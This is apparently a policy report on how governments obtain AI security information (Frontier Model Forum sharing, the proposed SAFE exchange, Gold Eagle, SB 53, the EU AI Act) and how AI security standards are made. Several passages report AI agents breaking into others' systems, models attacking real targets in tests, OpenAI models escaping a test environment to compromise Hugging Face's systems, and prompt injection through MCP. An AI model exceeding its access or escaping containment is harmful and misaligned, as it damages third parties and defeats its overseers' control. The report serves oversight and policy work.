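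In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum said the exchange had helped companies improve their models' security, but it didn't say how many items were shared or flaws fixed, so outsiders cannot verify the benefit.

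Governments have no right to any of this. The Frontier Model Forum's mandate includes sharing with governments, but it planned to expand first to other AI developers and later add channels that include governments "as needed". In May 2026, its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* still described sharing with governments as something to "explore".

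The same brief lists nine purposes for which a member may use what it receives, including improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents, but briefing a government is not one of them. A ministry on good terms with one member can ask what that company has found in its own models, but the company probably cannot pass on what a competitor told it under the agreement.

Some information reaches officials by other routes. Meserole told Congress that many leading developers have their own voluntary channels with the US government, including with CAISI. He urged lawmakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, arguing that trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. That argument is reasonable for Washington, which has those relationships, but it is of little use to a government that has none. It also favours the Forum's own arrangement.

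### SAFE: a proposal for sharing incidents

On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a wider exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft. Developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of essential services could take part.

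SAFE is mainly about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on other computers with little supervision. Members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without permission or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report one that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised, as well as some near misses. These reporting duties would apply even if the AI system, or the people running it, mistook the target for a simulation.

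Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the timetable. After an incident, a member would:

1. Preserve the evidence, including prompts, the agent's recorded steps, its use of tools, and its permissions and credentials.
2. Notify affected organisations as soon as possible.
3. Send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
4. Publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate.
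5. Provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

SAFE would then look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls against them. It could also publish tests, detection rules and model configurations that anyone could reuse.

The case for including near misses is strong. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out that ordinary disclosure of software flaws ends in a patch and an identification number, but when an agent uses access it should never have reached, there may be nothing to patch. An agent that tests a boundary and fails gets no news coverage, yet other companies running similar agents would want to know about it (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

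The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic is a serious gap in SAFE's membership. Muncaster notes that models from both companies attacked real targets during recent tests. A SAFE member that used one of their models could still report an incident with it, but SAFE would have no claim on what the companies learn from their own tests, where some of the most alarming incidents have happened.

The draft also has no safe harbour, a legal promise that a company will not suffer for what it reports. NVIDIA says there has been little resistance to the proposal, but companies have so far been asked only to support an idea, not to hand over an embarrassing report. The Alliance's model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where protection is a large part of what pilots get in return for reporting. They report to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties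 for unintentional violations reported within ten days. A coalition cannot promise such a waiver on a regulator's behalf. A government that wants SAFE to work could therefore offer this protection and ask for access to the reports in return.

Under the SAFE draft, government agencies would be "non-controlling observers". Anyone can read the published reports, so before joining, a ministry should ask whether observers may also read the confidential ones. It has time to ask, because the Open Secure AI Alliance still listed SAFE as a request for comments after moving to the Linux Foundation in September. Joining at that stage meant helping to write the rules, with no reports yet to read.

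### The US coordination group

The United States has also built its own channel. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a clearinghouse that would use AI models to find software vulnerabilities faster and get the fixes to those who need them, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Defense Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) run it, and companies take part voluntarily, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

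Gold Eagle brings AI developers together with operators of essential services, such as banks, hospitals and energy networks. One aim is to avoid duplicated work, since several companies with similar models may find the same flaw within days of each other. The White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said developers of open-source models were involved but did not name them, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Inside Privacy reported that the clearinghouse had begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities by the launch.

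Here the government sets the terms and sees the information itself, which neither the Forum's agreement nor the SAFE draft promises. The arrangement still depends on politics and on companies' willingness to cooperate. In October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies and essential services. CISA, one of the agencies that run Gold Eagle, was absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

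Gold Eagle serves American defenders, so an ally has to rely on its own ties with the agencies involved. On 15 July, for example, CISA and the National Security Agency joined the British and Dutch national cyber security centres and Japan's computer emergency response centre in publishing guidance on handling vulnerabilities. Agencies like these don't need a coalition to share information, although such sharing tends to favour countries whose agencies already have ties.

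### Reports that the law requires

The Forum's May brief distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and mostly voluntary, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a specific event, usually because the law requires it. Sharing can bring in weak signals early, while reporting gives a government information that a company might prefer to keep to itself.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The state's public records law does not apply to the reports. The office may pass them to the federal government, and from 2027 it must produce an anonymised annual summary, which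 is probably all that most other governments will see.

The definition is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters) or loss of control over a model only if this leads to death or injury. It also covers other catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody would probably not qualify, though SAFE wants to hear about just that kind of incident.

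New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline. From 1 January 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines for a first violation reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Forum warns in its brief that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if the authority expects a full analysis of the cause. The Forum's members are among the companies that have to report, so they have an interest in longer deadlines and narrower definitions. SAFE's timetable may avoid the reliability problem, because it has a brief first notice followed by fuller reports.

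The EU's AI Act shows how a law can help countries with no leading developer get information about AI incidents. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems, probably the same break-in that NVIDIA cited when it launched the Alliance. OpenAI informed both the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not cover future ones. Even so, the EU had a legal claim to the information without having to join a coalition or multilateral body.

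### Does joining a coalition buy research access?

There is little evidence that working with industry coalitions gives governments research they could not otherwise get. The Frontier Model Forum, the coalition with the most sensitive research, does not admit governments, and what it publishes is free to everyone. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from securing AI agents to testing for biological risks. The Forum reviews its work on AI and cyber attacks for hazards before publication, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream*, so the public versions may leave out details that a security agency would want. It plans to share some tools that are too sensitive to publish, but has not promised them to governments.

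A government gets votes by sponsoring CoSAI, but its officials can already read and help write the drafts for free. The Open Secure AI Alliance is built around open tools, which outsiders can also use. If SAFE starts to collect confidential reports and lets observers read them, observer status may become the first real example of membership giving access to unpublished material.

Coalitions give officials access to engineers. An official who joins a CoSAI workstream can discuss a draft with people who secure AI systems at Google, Cisco or IBM, and may learn from their objections which defences fail in practice. But the engineers don't have to answer the official's questions, and in an open meeting they say only what their employers are willing to let competitors hear.

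Formal bodies offer similar access. In SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, a country's experts see drafts early and work alongside engineers from AI companies. The country gets no models or threat intelligence, and a company will not give its unpublished test results to a committee of dozens of countries. But the country has its seat by right, so a supplier annoyed by a new law can't take away its committee papers or its vote, though it can stop sending engineers.

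A direct agreement with a developer is therefore the effective way for a government to get access to models and unpublished research. Even this may deliver only part of what the government wants, as Korea's unanswered request shows. But the Korean ministry could at least put its request to a company with the power to grant it, whereas no coalition can commit a member to open its laboratory.

### Legal limits on sharing

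Antitrust law is the first obstacle for companies, because competitors who exchange information can be accused of colluding. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' lawyers on the scope of its agreement and the necessary protections. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Export controls are a particular problem for international groups, because US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. A company may therefore say less when a foreign official joins a meeting.

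The Forum warns that companies will share less if what they report exposes them to liability. If a company admits in an exchange that its agent broke into a customer's network, the customer may sue and use the admission as evidence. The admission may also trigger a duty to report to a regulator. Meserole also asked when the public could obtain information that companies give agencies voluntarily. California exempted SB 53 reports from its public records law, and other governments could do the same for voluntary reports.

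Classification also limits what governments can share. If a security agency classifies the results of a test, it can't give them to engineers who lack clearance, or to another country without authorisation. The developer of the next model may then repeat a mistake that the agency already knows about. Companies also have less reason to keep sharing information if they get nothing back, so a government that wants useful information from them will have to decide how much it can declassify, and how fast.

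### States with no national AI developer

Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, so they have no domestic supplier to summon or regulate. The cheapest of several ways they can still seek access is to use open-weight models. A ministry that downloads one and runs it on its own computers keeps it even if the developer changes its terms. Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 shows that such models can do serious defensive work. However, the ministry needs suitable hardware and staff, and gets no promise of updates or help when something goes wrong.

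A larger or richer state can do what Britain did and build a testing institute that developers want to work with. Smaller states could pool their testers, because a joint institute would have more to offer a developer than five two-person teams. The EU also relies on market power, since a company that wants to sell to 450 million people has good reason to accept a reporting duty.

A programme like GTAC is quicker than any of these, and useful as long as it lasts. But an agency could build its daily work around a model and then lose it because the supplier or Washington objects to something the government has done. A regulator may also hesitate to investigate a company whose tools its colleagues need. An agency can limit the damage by keeping a second model ready and ensuring its staff can still do the most important tasks without either model.

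The table sets out the main channels. The last column matters most to a ministry that is about to depend on one of them.

| Channel | Good delivered | Eligible governments | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GTAC | Use of advanced models for defence | Those OpenAI approves, including South Korea and Japan | OpenAI; for foreign users, also the US government through export controls |
| Open-weight models | Use of models | Any with suitable hardware and staff | Nobody, for a copy already downloaded |
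| CAISI testing agreements | Testing before and after release; some joint research | United States | CAISI or the developer |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities | None | Member companies |
| SAFE (proposed) | Incident reports and recommended controls | Any invited agency, as an observer | The Alliance, or members that stop reporting |
| Gold Eagle | Vulnerabilities and fixes | United States | The White House, or companies that withdraw |
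| SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | California, which may inform the federal government | Lawmakers |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Reports of critical safety incidents | New York | Lawmakers |
| EU AI Act | Reports of serious incidents | The European Commission and, where appropriate, EU member states | EU lawmakers |
| CoSAI workstreams | Engineers' attention and early drafts | Any that signs the contributor agreement | CoSAI, or employers that withdraw their engineers |
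| SC 42 | Engineers' attention and early drafts | Any with a national body in the committee | The country itself; employers can withdraw their engineers |

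## How long a standard takes, and how coalition documents become formal standards

An engineer a country sends to SC 42 sees drafts early but may change jobs before the standard comes out. CoSAI can publish a paper less than two weeks after its contributors agree on the text. Most of the difference in speed comes from how many people must agree and how long they get to read the text.

### The stages side by side

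According to ISO, an ISO/IEC standard begins with a proposal, and committee members have three months to vote on it. If it passes, experts in a working group write a working draft. The committee comments on a revised version, the committee draft. Then every national body may vote, first on an enquiry draft and later on the final draft. Committees can skip some of these steps. Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II* (2024), a course for Norwegian committee members, shows the shortest path going straight from the proposal to the enquiry draft.

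| Step | ISO/IEC standard | CoSAI paper |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Committee members vote on a proposal: 12 weeks, or 8 if shortened | Contributors take up a subject in a workstream |
| Drafting | Appointed experts write a draft in a working group | Anyone who has signed the contributor agreement can help write, in a public repository |
| First check | The committee comments: usually 8 weeks | Workstream leaders seek agreement among contributors |
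| Main approval | All national bodies may vote on the enquiry draft: 12 weeks | The steering committee and board review the text: 5 days |
| Last approval | All national bodies may vote on the final draft: 8 weeks | The board holds a call for consensus: 3 to 5 days |

At these lengths, the ISO/IEC voting and comment periods add up to 40 weeks. The rest of the time is spent drafting and answering comments, since the experts have to deal with every objection a country sends in. Roberts and Ziosi give 18, 24 or 36 months as the development time for an ISO standard. ITU gives the same range but cites them, so it is not independent evidence. In an older ISO planner, three years was the default and two was accelerated. Under its rules, ISO counts development time from when the committee approves the project, so the vote on the proposal takes additional time.

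The table flatters CoSAI a little, because drafting takes months there too.

### A guide to a protocol that kept changing

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect an AI model to outside tools and data, such as a company's files or email. Anthropic released it in November 2024. Attackers can also use these connections, because a prompt injection in one file may cause the model to leak the others.

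CoSAI's practical guide to MCP security is dated 20 January 2026, 14 months after the protocol appeared. The guide covers threat models, access controls and secure ways to build MCP systems. The same workstream published its general principles for secure AI agents only six months earlier.

If someone had proposed an MCP security standard to SC 42 the month the protocol was released, the vote on the proposal would have ended in February 2025. The standard would have come out in August 2026 on the fastest track and in February 2028 on the slowest. In practice, nobody would have proposed it so early, because nobody knew yet whether the protocol would catch on.

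Starting early would also have had a drawback, because MCP kept changing. It had reached its fourth dated version by the time CoSAI published its guide. The second version, in March 2025, added a framework for authorisation, which controls who may use a connection. A committee that had settled its text before March 2025 would have written security advice for a protocol with no authorisation framework.

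SC 42 publishes little about attacks. SC 27, the committee for information security, handles ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on threats to AI systems. SC 42's nearest equivalent is probably ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 standard on the robustness of neural networks. It describes how to use formal methods, mathematical techniques that can prove a network's answer will stay the same as long as its input changes by less than a set amount. Such a proof helps against an attacker who alters a few pixels in a picture of a road sign.

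Even on an 18-month track, work on ISO/IEC 24029-2 must have begun by mid-2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its approach suits a network that sorts images better than a chatbot that reads emails from strangers, because there is no agreed measure of a "small" change to a sentence. The standard is still sound for the systems it was written for, but many ministries now worry more about other systems.

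### JTC 21 and the AI Act's missing standards

A late standard does more damage when a law depends on it. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring and law enforcement, and gave them until April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August, which the committee also missed, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

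Timing explains some of the delay. The request came more than a year before the EU published the final AI Act, so the experts began work on a law whose wording could still change. The timing was also awkward for companies. In a February 2026 panel discussion, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said that regulation had referred to standards "that do not yet exist". Her company had invested little in standards before, but now treated them as a top priority because it needed them to comply.

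JTC 21 could not simply adopt the SC 42 standards that overlap with its programme. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) notes that ISO and IEC guidelines keep legal compliance out of their standards, whereas a harmonised standard needs an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the law. The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023. In May 2024 the EU's AI Office indicated that it did not fully fit the final Act, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. JTC 21 therefore wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286.

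In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work and deliver the standards by the end of 2026. One measure allowed them to publish a standard straight after a positive enquiry vote, without a final vote, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. At the end of that month, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as the first harmonised standard for the Act, but companies could not rely on it for a presumption of compliance until 14 October, after the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal. That was 41 months after the request. The standard covers only quality management, and standards on cybersecurity, risk management and logging were still in development in October.

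Most of the law's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published an amendment that postponed them to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late standards among the reasons companies faced a heavier burden than expected, along with member states' delays in setting up authorities and assessment arrangements.

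The Commission first proposed that the rules start once standards and other support were ready, or by a set date at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will now apply whether or not JTC 21 finishes. If it doesn't, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead. Critics doubt that more time will solve much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and complains that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, a problem that faster work on standards would not fix.

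Manufacturers can partly get around this gap for security. The amendment repeats a rule from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. Under this rule, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them. The most capable general-purpose models have no equivalent rule. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for them. It points their developers to a code of practice, but following the code brings no presumption of compliance.

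JTC 21 missed the AI Act's deadline, but it was not slow by European standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms meant to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four. EN 18286 took just over three years from request to adoption. The Commission had originally allowed 23 months for the whole set, which seems unrealistic given how much of the science was unsettled.

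### The fast procedure for outside specifications

A coalition that has already written a good specification can ask ISO and IEC to adopt it. Their joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, of which SC 42 is a part, has a procedure for "publicly available specifications". It works in three steps:

1. An outside organisation applies to become a recognised submitter, and JTC 1's national bodies vote on the application.
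2. The organisation sends in a finished specification, with a report on how it meets JTC 1's criteria.
3. The text skips the working group and the committee draft and goes straight to the enquiry vote, where the usual majorities apply.

SPDX is the best-known recent case in software security. It is a format for listing a piece of software's components, so that a hospital, for example, can quickly find out whether it runs a library with a newly discovered flaw. The Linux Foundation's community had developed the format through about ten years of use before a sister organisation, the Joint Development Foundation, submitted version 2.2.1 to ISO and IEC, so the vote was quick. ISO and IEC published it as ISO/IEC 5962 in August 2021.

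OASIS, which hosts CoSAI, has also used the fast procedure. It approved CSAF 2.0, a format for machine-readable security advisories, in November 2022, and ISO and IEC published it as a standard in 2025. Even with the fast procedure, a finished text can take more than two years to become a formal standard.

CoSAI has prepared for this kind of transfer. ISO needs permission to copy, sell and revise an outsider's text before publishing it, and assurance that contributors won't enforce patents unreasonably against users. CoSAI's contributors sign their licence agreement before they start, because asking hundreds of people for this years later would be impractical.

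The content of CoSAI's documents is further from ready than the legal terms. The recent work it lists consists of guides, frameworks, principles and short executive briefs, while the fast procedure suits a specification with testable requirements, such as SPDX. The MCP guide would probably need a rewrite first, and might need another by the time of the vote to cover a newer version of the protocol.

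Countries can also be given more material than they can properly review. In 2007 the industry association Ecma used JTC 1's second fast route, called the fast track, for Microsoft's office document format, Office Open XML. The text was more than 6,000 pages long, and national bodies had five months to examine it. They voted it down that September and submitted about 3,500 comments. Delegates met for five days in February 2008 to settle the comments, and decided most of the responses without discussing them individually. The format was approved that spring, and four countries appealed without success. An AI security guide would be far shorter, but national experts would still be reviewing a finished text that its authors know much better than they do.

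### EU identification for public purchasing

European governments have a shorter route if they only want to use a specification in procurement. Under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, the Commission can "identify" an information technology specification that no formal body has adopted, which lets public buyers refer to it in their tenders. A member state or the Commission can start the process, and the Commission consults a platform of governments, industry and other groups before it decides.

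The regulation sets conditions that resemble the WTO's principles. A non-profit organisation must have developed the specification through an open, transparent process based on consensus. It must already have market acceptance and must not conflict with European standards, and users must be able to license any essential patents on fair terms.

OASIS approved version 2.1 of the Universal Business Language, a format for electronic invoices and orders, in November 2013. Less than a year later, in October 2014, the European Commission identified it for use in public purchasing, which was enough for a government that wanted to specify the format in a contract. ISO and IEC adopted it in 2015.

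A CoSAI specification could in principle follow the same path, although the market acceptance condition would rule out anything very new. Identification lets a buyer name the specification but, unlike a citation in the Official Journal, gives a company no presumption that it complies with the AI Act.

The Commission's October proposal would replace the regulation. It would allow wider use of outside specifications under set conditions and let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for open technology, and expects open-source groups to benefit significantly. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it, so a coalition cannot rely on the new rules yet.

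### The route Britain opened itself

A government can also write the first draft and give it to a standards body. In May 2024 Britain's technology ministry published a draft code of practice on the cyber security of AI and asked for comments. In January 2025 it issued the final version, a voluntary code with 13 principles covering a system from design to end of life. The ministry said from the outset that it wanted the text to become the basis of a global standard, and took it to ETSI.

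ETSI published TS 104 223, a technical specification that its technical committee could approve alone, in April 2025. To turn it into a full European Standard, ETSI needed approval from the national standards organisations, which they gave by the end of the year. ETSI announced the standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026.

About 20 months passed between Britain's first public draft and a European Standard, and only a year between the final code and the standard. The 20-month process was close in length to the fastest ISO track, and it included a public consultation. The text also received more review than a typical coalition paper, since the ministry answered comments on the draft before ETSI's members and then the national bodies examined it.

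Britain had done this before with its 2018 code on the security of internet-connected consumer devices, which became an ETSI specification in February 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Officials therefore knew the committee and the procedure, and had a precedent to show companies. A ministry doing this for the first time would probably need longer.

EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard. The method also depends on people who can write the first draft. Britain could draw on its National Cyber Security Centre, which published guidelines for secure AI development with agencies from other countries in November 2023. The US standards agency NIST is trying a similar approach by writing early drafts for formal bodies to take up.

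### What formal bodies can standardise

Speed would matter less if formal bodies could settle any question given enough time. Roberts and Ziosi tested whether they can, using the hard case of standards to make large language models fair. They conducted 50 semi-structured interviews with people who write standards in formal bodies, people who work for rival groups such as industry coalitions, and people in government and companies who use the standards. They deliberately sought a wide range of views because people who write standards have an interest in writing more of them. One interviewee said that some standards writers see every problem as one for ISO to solve.

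Most interviewees thought international standards could play some part. Governments and companies trust the formal bodies' procedures, and those bodies have produced standards that people use. But a committee has to put its disagreements in technical terms, and fairness often depends on values. A rule of thumb in US employment law treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. One interviewee said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain.

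Language models make this harder. Researchers know several ways to reduce bias in a system with a single task, such as sorting job applications, because they can compare the outcomes for each group. But a language model produces text for thousands of purposes, and its developer may change it every few months, so there is no settled method for a committee to agree on.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should leave the "leading edge" to others and standardise practices that are already well established. A formal standard could require a company to test its models for bias, keep records and assign responsibility. A coalition or a government institute would then supply the detailed tests and update them as models change. Two coalitions, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, already have formal links with SC 42, but Roberts and Ziosi found that SC 42's ties with government AI safety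 institutes were weak.

The authors chose a single case and say it is not meant to represent every subject, so their findings may not all apply to security. Differences in values should matter less in security, since a British and an American engineer can agree that an attacker has stolen a password. Speed is probably a bigger problem, because attackers change their methods on purpose. The proposed division of labour therefore fits security quite well. A formal standard can require a company to test for prompt injection, while a coalition keeps the list of attacks up to date.

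The study also considers whether coalitions should replace the formal bodies, as newer groups did for the internet. Internet companies had to agree on common protocols for their products to work together. AI companies can sell a model without meeting any safety standard, so they have less reason to write a demanding one unless a government or a customer pushes them. Formal standards are also already used in laws and certificates.

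Etienne Chaponniere of Qualcomm made a similar comparison at the February panel that Digital Watch transcribed. He said a telecoms company cannot ship a product that doesn't comply with the relevant standard, whereas AI safety standards usually come after the products.

### The price of speed

Quick approval saves time mostly by giving outsiders less time to read. CoSAI's five days are enough for its steering committee, whose members may have followed a paper for months, but too short for a hospital regulator that hears of the text in the final week. CoSAI partly makes up for this by keeping its workstreams' repositories public. The regulator could have read the drafts all along if it knew about them, but nobody is obliged to ask for its opinion.

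Formal bodies face the same trade-off when they hurry. CEN and CENELEC allowed their AI committee to skip the final vote, where countries can check how the drafters dealt with their comments. Roberts and Ziosi warn that JTC 1's fast procedures invite corporate capture because they bring less rigorous scrutiny, and that even these procedures are slow compared with AI development. In November 2026, the EU's own watchdog, the European Ombudsman, called for more openness in how the standards organisations do this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

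More participation can also slow standards work. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that some newcomers could not attend regularly, and that others joined late and reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. One thought it took more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process, and the shortest ISO project lasts 18 months. A ministry that sends a new person to each meeting will add to the delay and gain little from attending.

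Once a coalition document becomes an ISO standard, revising it takes longer. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, and a substantial change goes through much of the same procedure again. The SPDX community released version 2.3 in November 2022 and version 3.0, a major redesign, in April 2024, while the ISO standard was still version 2.2.1, published in 2021. A buyer who asked for "the ISO standard" in 2024 was therefore requesting an older format than the one SPDX's developers recommended.

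A coalition can correct a guide within weeks, but it has no duty to do so. If the sponsors lose interest or the main author changes jobs, the guide stays online and goes out of date. ISO's regular reviews at least require a decision to keep, revise or withdraw each standard.

Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum argued at the February panel that standards for processes, such as how a company manages risk, hold up fairly well as models improve, while specific tests need regular updates. Lee Wan Sie, a Singaporean official, nonetheless hoped to take testing methods through ISO within about a year. That would be faster than ISO's shortest ordinary track, and the methods would need revision soon afterwards.

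A ministry that cannot wait for a formal standard can use a coalition's guide in the meantime. It should record the date and version it adopts and name an official to check for changes, because advice on a protocol like MCP may be out of date within months.

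## Who is represented, and whose standards count as legitimate

A hospital that connects an AI model to its patient records may follow CoSAI's security guide because no formal standard exists yet. The hospital's patients and its regulator had no vote on the guide. Its legitimacy depends on whether they have good reason to accept it anyway, and political scientists have developed three tests for this.

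### Participation, procedure and results

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf took two tests of legitimacy from Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people. Input legitimacy, "by the people", depends on whether decisions come from the preferences of those who must live with them. Output legitimacy, "for the people", depends on whether decisions serve those people's common interest and solve problems they could not solve alone.

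Vivien Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a test of the procedure between input and output. She called it "throughput", and it covers how competent, accountable, transparent and open to outsiders the decision-making is.

Schmidt argues that good results can make up for thin participation, and wide participation for mediocre results. Good procedure can't make up for a lack of participation or results, but biased or incompetent procedure discredits both. A standards committee that keeps thorough minutes therefore gains little legitimacy from them if no patient group took part, and a hidden conflict of interest could discredit a standard that works well.

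Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about governments, which can force people to obey, whereas most standards are voluntary. Werle and Iversen (2006), in *Promoting Legitimacy in Technical Standardization*, argue that even voluntary standards need some kind of democratic legitimacy, and the book chapter *Legitimacy of ICT Standardization* identifies Schmidt's three tests as the most relevant for information technology. It seems reasonable to ask more of a standard as it gains legal force. A guide that companies can ignore mainly has to work, but a harmonised standard shapes how companies comply with the law, so the people that law protects have a stronger claim to a say in it.

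### What coalitions and formal bodies can claim

Industry coalitions rely mostly on results for their legitimacy. Their engineers build the models, know how they fail and can publish advice within months. They have the expertise, but proof that their advice works is harder to find. It would require comparing break-ins at companies that follow a guide with break-ins at similar companies that don't.

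Scharpf's output test also depends on whose interests the results serve. Suppliers could write technically sound advice that leaves most of the burden on their customers, for example by telling hospitals to filter dangerous inputs that the suppliers could have blocked themselves. That advice might well prevent attacks and still fail the test.

Formal bodies rely more on participation and procedure for their legitimacy, including national votes, comment periods and rights of appeal. These features also underlie the WTO's principles for international standards. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation on ISO, argues that private international institutions increasingly need democratic justifications, and studies how ISO has presented itself as it has moved into social subjects.

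The procedural claim largely holds, but the claim to broad participation holds better for countries than for the people in them. Lewis and colleagues note that large multinational companies supply most of the participants because they can afford teams of experienced experts, while charities, small firms and academics struggle to keep up. They add that weaker European groups may lose still more influence when JTC 21 adopts a text from ISO and IEC, since experts from around the world wrote it. ISO, IEC and the European bodies also tend to confine ethics and fundamental rights to technical reports, which set no requirements. That is a sensible limit for bodies with a weak democratic mandate, but standards under the AI Act are supposed to protect those rights.

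Scharpf identified the typical weakness of consensus, which is that the search for agreement may prevent any effective solution when interests conflict. Europe's AI standards were a partial failure of this kind, because their lateness helped to delay most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. However fair the committee's procedure was, the delay leaves people without the protection those rules would have given them.

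### Three groups of states that could write standards

Governments could also write standards together through their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues for this. The institutes have technical experts inside government, already work with each other across borders, and can bring a country's companies and researchers together.

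The paper compares three groups of states on three criteria. Responsiveness means revising standards to keep up with changes in AI. Legitimacy means involving many kinds of stakeholders, limiting industry capture and having the endorsement of all relevant countries. Expertise means having the technical knowledge to write specific, checkable requirements.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
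|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting what a model does |

The Seoul signatories are the EU and ten countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States. They are few and fairly like-minded, so they could agree on standards quickly, revise them often and use their institutes' research to write them. But most are rich, and China might reject their standards. The established standards bodies might also resent losing their leading role, and most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff. The group could later submit its texts to SC 42 to make them international standards.

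A deal between the United States and China would draw on top experts, and other countries would probably copy what the two largest AI powers agreed. The talks would likely be private and exclude industry, civil society and most other countries. China might hesitate to join a forum full of American allies, and Washington distrusts China's role in standards work. The paper therefore suggests starting with subjects that build trust, such as what to do after an incident.

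SC 42 has the broadest membership and ISO's reputation behind it, but it works slowly. Its members are general standards organisations, which mostly lack deep knowledge of AI and have to rely on domestic stakeholders. The paper warns that this reliance could lead to industry capture. An institute could help by advising its national body or by having one of its experts nominated to a working group.

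These ratings are judgements, and a couple look doubtful. The US-China group gets "medium" for legitimacy even though closed talks between two states would fail almost any test of procedure. The rating seems to reflect the two countries' power to spread a standard more than any reason others have to accept it. SC 42's "low" for expertise describes the national bodies, but many of the people who draft its texts are company engineers. SC 42 lacks expertise independent of the companies, which is a good argument for sending institute staff.

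The comparison leaves out industry coalitions. They would probably score the same as the Seoul group, high on speed and expertise and low on legitimacy, although the Seoul governments at least answer to voters.

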